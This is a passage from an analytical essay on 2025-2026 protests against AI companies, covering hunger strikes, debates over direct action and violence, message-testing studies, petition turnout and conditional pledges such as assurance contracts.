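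Trazzi ended his hunger strike within about a week. Reichstadter continued for 30 days until, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded publicly, though several news outlets covered the strikes.

Elliot Callender, who is 22, began his own strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He opposes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike:

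| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| A warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every Anthropic product | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty | Anthropic |
| Ratification of a treaty that halts AI research, development and training | Governments |
| Executive action to stop recursive self-improvement within the United States | California or the federal government |
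| He decides that his time would be better spent on something else | Callender |
| A credible new theory of how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| A collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours | No one in particular |
| His health falls past limits he has set himself | Callender |

The first condition is the cleverest. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Callender asked it to tell customers too, and to explain the reasoning. This would cost the company far less than stopping its research, and refusing would be awkward to explain. By contrast, no company would hand over 80 per cent of its revenue to save one stranger from hunger.

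A hunger strike puts pressure on its target by making it look responsible for the striker's suffering. Callender told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go 40 days or more. Going that long would put his health at serious risk. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 survived between 46 and 73 days. They were in the custody of the government they were fighting, whereas Callender can go home whenever he likes and has said that he will stop if his health gets too bad. This limit is sensible, but it means Anthropic can probably wait for him to stop.

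Others have joined Callender for short periods. Sky Parker planned a four-day fast, and several people skipped Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*). Skipping one meal lets people with a higher threshold take part, as the one-day events at Greenham did. By 2 December, the tenth day of Callender's fast, nobody had met any of his conditions. If Anthropic adds the warning, he intends to demand the same of OpenAI.

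### Would people who believed it do more?

Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, points to a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates' warnings and their openness to drastic measures. Sceptics often argue that if advocates really thought everyone might die within ten years, they would be chaining themselves to doors, and that since almost none of them are, they can't really believe it.

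Olson's argument is a good reason to doubt this inference, since someone can be certain of the danger and still gain almost nothing personally from joining a blockade. Millions of Americans in 1981 thought nuclear war was likely, but very few went to prison over it.

The charge has more force against effective altruists who count everyone's life equally. By their arithmetic, if joining a blockade and spending perhaps a week in jail lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it would do as much good for people now alive as giving about $38,000 to GiveWell's charities. Someone who reasons this way can't object that the chance of success is small, because they accept small chances elsewhere.

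They can reply that a blockade may lead to more deaths instead of fewer. Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke an "immune response" from society and to let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminals. The French experiment in which extreme climate protests reduced support for the cause is some evidence for his view. The evidence on mild disruption is more mixed.

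In *Alistair's Shortform*, an online discussion about blockading OpenAI, one participant objected that if most people worried about AI think a blockade would do harm, a few who disagree should not go ahead on their own. If ten groups consider the idea separately, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful blockade would help, the chance that at least one acts is about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The participant thought it applied less to protests against fossil fuel companies.

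This is a good reason to consult other people before acting, but not to wait for a majority. Nearly every movement in the earlier cases started with a minority whom most sympathisers thought unwise. A community whose members work at the companies, or take money from people who do, also has its own reasons to dislike blockades.

Many people can also do something more useful than protest. An engineer who spends many months waiting for trial, as Kaufmyn did, may lose research time worth more than the publicity. This is a fair reason not to protest, but only for people who actually spend that time working on the problem.

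The accusation "you would do more if you believed it" becomes dangerous if people accept its logic and keep escalating, because it has no obvious stopping point short of violence. Every organised group here rejects violence on principle, and there are also practical reasons to reject it. Hurting one person would not stop the work, because several companies in several countries are building these systems. It would also give governments a reason to treat everyone who worries about extinction as a threat.

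### Violence at the edge of the movement

Stop AI co-founder Kirchner, then 27, seems to have come close to abandoning non-violence in November 2025. He told a friend that he was finished and that it was "too late" for non-violence, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. His friends warned police that OpenAI's staff might be in danger, and the company locked down its offices on 21 November. He missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He then vanished. There is no report that he hurt anyone at OpenAI. At her press conference months later, Kaufmyn turned to the camera and begged him to get in touch.

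In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who is also accused of trying to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatening to burn the building down. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. But he had been active on PauseAI's Discord chat server, and reporters asked what he had read and written there.

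The two cases show that different kinds of groups can respond very differently. Kirchner's friends knew him well enough to notice that he had changed, and they called the police even though it brought their own group bad publicity. An organisation can't watch thousands of strangers in a chat room that closely. PauseAI can forbid its members to break the law, but it can't expel someone who never joined.

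Other attacks in 2026 had little to do with extinction. The same month, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician and left a note with the words "no data centers". In September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, told the Guardian that more anti-AI violence was quite likely if governments ignored demands for accountability. His forecast is based on a handful of incidents, and the people behind them appear to have had several different grievances.

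### Whether to build a mass movement

In the 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that safety advocates could start a popular movement but not steer it. He reasoned that people would join for many reasons and the movement would end up demanding what most of them wanted, which might not be what reduces the risk of catastrophe. He also argued that a loud campaign would provoke organised opposition and make AI safety a partisan issue, so specialists would find it harder to win narrow technical rules.

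PauseAI's British branch argues the opposite in *One year of PauseAI UK*. It says that organising large numbers of citizens to call for a pause will "robustly help make the future go better", because politicians are more likely to take serious action under public pressure. Social Change Lab, the research group James Ozden founded, reviewed research on protest in 2022 and found more general support, concluding that movements can shift public opinion and votes by a few percentage points. Much of that research is about civil rights, the climate and other causes with a longer history, so its findings may not apply to a danger many voters have only just heard of.

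There is already some evidence for Leicht's worry about steering. PauseAI UK calls the February march a successful coalition with equal numbers from PauseAI and Pull the Plug, but one participant guessed from online registrations that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops, and an assembly might not choose a pause. The woman on the chair in September spoke about the chance of AI destroying everyone within ten years, but also about data centres causing drought, according to a Turkish report, *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*. When Miller handed out leaflets in Brixton, many people wanted to talk about pupils' thinking skills or sloppy work at the office, while young people talked more about "killing everyone".

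The history of the Nuclear Freeze campaign supports both sides. Randall Forsberg lost control of the campaign's timetable when politicians adopted the cause, and Congress produced only a weak House resolution. But the campaign worried Reagan's officials enough that they changed how he talked about nuclear war, which no group of specialists had managed to do.

The movement's sources of funding are a further weakness. An anonymous donor from the AI industry backs Pull the Plug, and technology insiders fund several other campaigns. Opponents can therefore describe a popular movement as a few rich people's project, which will be partly true while the crowds stay small.

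Leicht's advice was probably better when he gave it than it is now. In 2025 safety advocates could still choose whether to start a mass movement. By late 2026 people were organising against AI anyway, over jobs, schools, electricity and water, and if safety advocates stayed away, those people would set all of the demands. Advocates who join still have to decide which compromises they would accept. A law that slowed data centre construction to protect the water supply might also slow AI, or might move the same computers to another country.

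### When the harm is next door

Opposition to data centres has grown without depending on belief in extinction risk. In Scotland, where companies plan at least 21 data centres, the supporter list of the conservation charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland grew from 400 to 4,000. Its director calls this "a campaign of nerds", because supporters study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests.

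Olson's inequality helps explain the difference. Suppose a household expects a data centre next door to cost it £20,000 in noise and lost property value, and one more well-researched objection raises the chance that the council refuses permission by one in 1,000. The objection is worth £20 to that household, which may be enough to justify the evening it takes to write. In the earlier example, averting a danger worth $1 million gave each person a benefit of one cent. A local campaign also has a specific building to oppose and an official who can refuse permission.

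People will not necessarily accept arrest more readily when the harm is their own. The Scottish campaigners have lawful routes that might work, so they have less reason to break the law. In the clearest case with arrests, activists climbed the fence of a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam in November 2026, lit flares and clashed with police. One officer was slightly hurt. According to Gândul's *Un centru de date AI aflat în construcție în Amsterdam*, one protester gave three reasons: the water and power that Amsterdam could not spare, Microsoft's work for the Israeli military and American immigration police, and the damage to the planet. Two of these reasons were about harm to other people as well as himself.

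The coalition behind that week's wider protests, which involved more than 100 groups across Europe, said it had neither instigated nor promoted the direct action in Amsterdam. The coalition includes branches of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, so people annoyed by direct action against data centres can support a well-known moderate organisation instead, as they could when Just Stop Oil annoyed them.

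### What has changed so far

No AI company is known to have slowed its work because of a protest. Amodei never met Reichstadter's demands, and by early December 2026 Callender had won no concession either. Police ended the blockade of OpenAI by cutting the chain.

Protesters may have more influence on employees, who walk past them and can change a company from inside. Krueger doubted this after the November rallies, saying that some of Anthropic's staff had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". But an employee with doubts is unlikely to tell a protester about them and may take months to act.

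The measurable gains are in the movement's size. London marches grew from dozens of people to hundreds, and for at least one week PauseAI gained volunteers at more than ten times its rate before the Hugging Face incident. Much of this growth was due to the incident and to Coxon. PauseAI contributed by already having local branches and a place to sign up when people became frightened. The Freeze campaign also benefited from Reagan's talk of limited nuclear war, and lost much of its momentum when he sounded more peaceful.

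Nobody can yet separate the protests' effect on public opinion from the effect of news about AI. Surveying the same people before and after a large protest, as researchers did around the M25 blockade, would help, but alarming stories about AI were so frequent in 2026 that it would be difficult to find a week with few of them for comparison.

Stop AI has begun to shift its protests from OpenAI to legislators. Kaufmyn and her colleagues were already moving their demonstrations to San Francisco's City Hall before the court barred her from OpenAI's premises. Legislators, she said, are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hopes to start with the president of the city's board of supervisors, whom she knows personally.

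## What would move the wider public on AI: message tests and conditional pledges

Far more people worry about AI than protest against it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI, yet the marches in London and San Francisco drew only hundreds. Campaigners disagree about which danger to stress to the wider public. Some have also begun asking people for pledges that take effect only if many others make them too.

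### Eighteen messages about AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. (The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* summarises the same study.) In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

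Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well, even among people without children. Existential risk had the lowest average score. In the detailed results, it was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the study's abstract says it came last in every group.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly, but it measures only how messages compare with one another. One of the 18 messages would rank first even if none of them would get anyone to sign a petition. The scores can't show how many people a message about jobs would mobilise, or that a message about extinction would mobilise nobody. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter, and they often thought it was up to them to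 retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why messages about existential risk did poorly. The first is that people dismiss or avoid reminders of death to protect themselves. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than 500-fold in three years, so a forecast of very rapid AI progress can sound absurd even if the arithmetic is right. The third is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

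The researchers acknowledge that they did not test any of these explanations. The explanation about death is hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Freeze, whose speakers described burned bodies to audiences who then joined the campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many people in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so nuclear war did not feel remote to them. That is reasonable, but it relies on the third explanation and suggests that the first matters less. Exponential growth bias could explain why people think dangerous AI is far off, but not why they dislike a message that doesn't mention speed.

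### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that people can take extinction seriously when they hear the argument at length. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. At Harvard in March 2026, he spent 13 minutes summarising the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterwards.

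Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People chose from ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of "40 to 60" and "60 to 80", so the median moved up by a single range. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The less people had already heard about the subject, the more they moved:

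| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and they already put the risk at about 50 per cent when they arrived. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. Someone who finds the subject ridiculous or unbearable would have stayed at home, so the results are little evidence of how such a person would respond. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the talk was less persuasive than the results from the remaining 89 suggest.

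The study also had no control group of similar people who answered twice but heard something else in between. Random changes of mind would have lowered about as many estimates as they raised, so chance is a poor explanation for 29 rising and six falling. But people who have just heard an hour of discussion about a danger may feel they are expected to report more concern, and without a control group Kestin and Soares cannot separate that pressure from the effect of the argument. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

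The two studies are compatible because the first compared single messages shown to people who had not asked for them, while the second measured the effect of an hour's discussion among people who wanted to hear it. Extinction may work poorly as a slogan but still persuade people who are willing to listen to the argument. Neither study measured whether anyone acted afterwards.

### Jobs first or extinction first

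Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already care about. For example, they argue that public anger over teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Such laws would also help against catastrophic risks, and parents could support them without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The researchers admit that politicians might stop at something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots.

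After thinking about this for about a year, a PauseAI organiser came to the opposite view, that extinction should be prominent in everything the group does, even when a protest is about something narrower, such as a company's broken promise. The organiser had expected people who joined for other reasons to come round to extinction risk later, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case too. But recruiting them proved harder than expected. An 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, and the organiser saw no response. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

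This experience can't show whether people recruited through immediate harms go on to worry about extinction, because hardly any were recruited, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that they don't. The artists may have wanted payment for the use of their work, which a pause on new models would not have given them. A group that asked for payment might have done better, but it would have been a different campaign.

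The people who turn up to protest seem to be mainly those who fear the worst. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* gives the impression of one observer that most of the protesters thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone. If that is typical, fear of extinction motivates a few people strongly, while concern about jobs is common but weaker. It might then make sense for a campaign that needs votes to use a different message from one that needs people to risk arrest.

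What a protest demands can matter as much to potential supporters as the danger it warns about. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining a San Francisco march that July because its demand was precise. The protesters wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if every other major company credibly did the same. Like the Nuclear Freeze, the march called for a mutual halt. Sloan would not have joined if its message had been just that AI is bad.

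Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest a way to combine the messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women responded to scripts about AI. The first script moved from present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to possible catastrophes, citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

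This fits the idea that people need an example they can picture, and counts against the idea that they shut out anything frightening. But Engagious changed other parts of the script too, and a few focus groups cannot show how common a reaction is. Participants in the first round had supported all six policies they were offered, including government safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to get support for regulation without persuading people that AI could cause extinction, though none of these policies required participants to give anything up.

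### From saying yes to signing

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They offered each person a choice of three petitions about AI and automation, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43 per cent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 per cent signed on the petition website, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

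Some of this drop was due to inconvenience. The polling company did not allow a link beside the question, so people had to finish the survey and then go to another website. But signing a petition is about the least a campaign can ask of anyone. Only 36 per cent of the signatures were for the pessimistic petition, so about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed signed it.

The survey also included an experiment on the theme that did best in the message test. Battiston and colleagues showed randomly chosen respondents a statement from a fictional politician warning that AI and automation would destroy jobs and make working conditions worse. Compared with seeing no statement, the warning raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not make respondents significantly more willing to sign any petition. Optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness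 to sign by 3 to 3.5 points.

The warning about lost jobs changed what people wanted from politicians but not what they were willing to do themselves, so such warnings may not bring people out to protest. But the experiment took place before the alarming events of 2026, and people may have discounted the warning because it came from a politician. The experiment also didn't test a statement about extinction, so it can't show which message works better.

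Polls about AI policy often leave out the cost. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of Americans wanted the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI rather than give technology companies incentives to beat other countries. The question did not specify who would pay for the help. The climate survey asked people for 1 per cent of their income, and pollsters could similarly ask how much more people would pay for goods or services if AI developed more slowly. Donations and cancelled subscriptions would be better evidence than survey answers, because people would have given something up.

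A strike or walkout is a harder test of commitment than a weekend march. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on Tuesday 20 October 2026. Its partners included the protest group Stop the AI Race, a nurses' union and the Women's March, so it brought together people with very different reasons to object to AI. Anyone who left work to take part could lose pay or annoy their employer, so taking part was a stronger signal than signing the campaign's petition.

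### How an assurance contract works

Assurance contracts are meant for people who hold back because they expect to be nearly alone. Suppose each of 100 people would join a protest only if at least 50 others did. All 100 would be content to protest together, but nobody goes first, so the protest doesn't happen.

An organiser finds people who would each protest if at least 50 others did, and asks them to sign a pledge that takes effect only if 51 people sign by a certain date. The number has to be 51 because, with 50 signatures, each signer would be joined by only 49 others. If too few people sign, the pledge lapses and nobody has to protest. Otherwise, all the signers protest.

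To see what each person gains by signing, suppose protesting costs a person $10 in time and travel. If at least 51 of the 100 people protest, they win something worth $30 to each of the 100, including those who stay at home.

| How many others sign | Result for someone who signs | Result for someone who doesn't sign or protest |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | The pledge lapses: $0 | The pledge lapses: $0 |
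| Exactly 50 | The protest goes ahead: $30 − $10 = $20 | The pledge lapses: $0 |
| 51 or more | The protest goes ahead: $20 | The protest goes ahead without them: $30 |

People who are willing to do their part if enough others do can sign safely, because they will never have to protest in a crowd that is too small. But the last row shows that people still do better by free riding when plenty of others have signed. The organiser could remove that temptation by requiring all 100 signatures, which would make every one decisive, but then a single refusal would stop the protest.

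The contract also needs a way to make people keep their pledges. Crowdfunding sites take the money in advance and return it if the project misses its target. That method doesn't work for a pledge to attend a protest, because organisers can't collect attendance in advance.

### Signing in secret

A refund does not protect people who fear being punished for signing. Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, considers employees who want to criticise their employer. An ordinary open letter exposes the first signers before anyone knows how many will follow. Cashman proposes collecting the signatures privately and publishing them all at once when there are enough to protect everyone named. If too few people sign, whoever holds the signatures destroys them.

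In Cashman's example, one person has already signed a public letter. Four colleagues agree with it, but the first will sign only if the letter then has at least two names, the second if it has three, and the last two if it has five. The first two join in turn, bringing the total to three. The other two don't sign, because whoever went next would be only the fourth name. If someone trustworthy holds both of their signatures and publishes them together, the letter goes from three names to five. Another colleague who needs six names can then sign publicly without the intermediary.

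The obvious alternative is a public call to action, such as asking everyone to post their names at noon. No one has to keep a list that could leak, but each person risks acting without enough others. This risk is smaller in a large group. Suppose each person who agrees to take part has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, and they are safe if at least 88 per cent do. The chance of falling short is about 20 per cent with 100 people and under 2 per cent with 1,000. Cashman points out that this reasoning can fail if one threat frightens many people at once, because their decisions are then no longer independent.

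A contract removes the risk of low turnout but adds the risk of a leak. Encryption can make it harder for any one person to read the list, but an employer might still work out who has been asked to sign. The model also assumes that adding a name never makes the other signers less safe, which would be wrong if the new signer were notorious.

People may also not sign at all. Suppose two people would each gain $20 if both their names appeared, and signing takes effort worth $1. Each should sign only if they think there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the other will. If both are more pessimistic than that, neither signs, although both would have been better off if they had both signed. Cashman's results are mathematical, so they show what such a contract could achieve under these assumptions, not how many real employees would use one. Some experimental evidence supports the premise that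 numbers matter. University students voting on a controversial question made their willingness to be named depend on how many others agreed with them.

Secret signatures would be most useful to staff at AI companies. A contract that kept names secret until enough colleagues had joined might have let the anonymous signers of the *Right to Warn* letter give their names. Most of the public can criticise AI without fear of being fired. They have more reason to worry that a small march will waste their day, so an ordinary conditional pledge may be enough for them.

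### The pledge to march on Washington

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a conditional pledge, *March to Stop Superintelligence*. People who sign it promise to march in Washington for an international treaty against building superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, and say they will otherwise turn to other strategies. They think a small march can send the wrong message. The page's designer writes in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that it is not obvious small protests achieve anything.

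In August 2026, nearly a year after the book came out, MIRI was still inviting people to pledge and telling them that the march would happen only if 100,000 others pledged too. The organisers have set no deadline and say reaching that number could take months or years. This gives them time to benefit from events such as the Hugging Face attack, but early pledgers may have moved away or lost interest before there is a date.

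The pledge takes effect when enough people have promised to march, so the crowd could still be small. If pledgers marched at the rate at which Battiston's respondents signed petitions, 100,000 pledges would produce about 7,000 marchers. People who looked for the march page are probably more committed than people answering a survey, but travelling to Washington takes far more effort than clicking a link. Some might decide that such a large crowd didn't need them, as some students in Hong Kong may have done. The organisers could ask for a deposit and return it to those who march, though that would put off some of the people they need.

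The message affects the pledge too. One commenter on the designer's post had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, and suspected that more people would pledge if the page appealed to everyone who thinks superintelligence should not be built. The page instead frames the march around the book's much stronger claim that if anyone builds it, everyone will die. That claim may attract the most determined marchers, but 100,000 people is hundreds of times the size of the crowds that have marched against AI so far.
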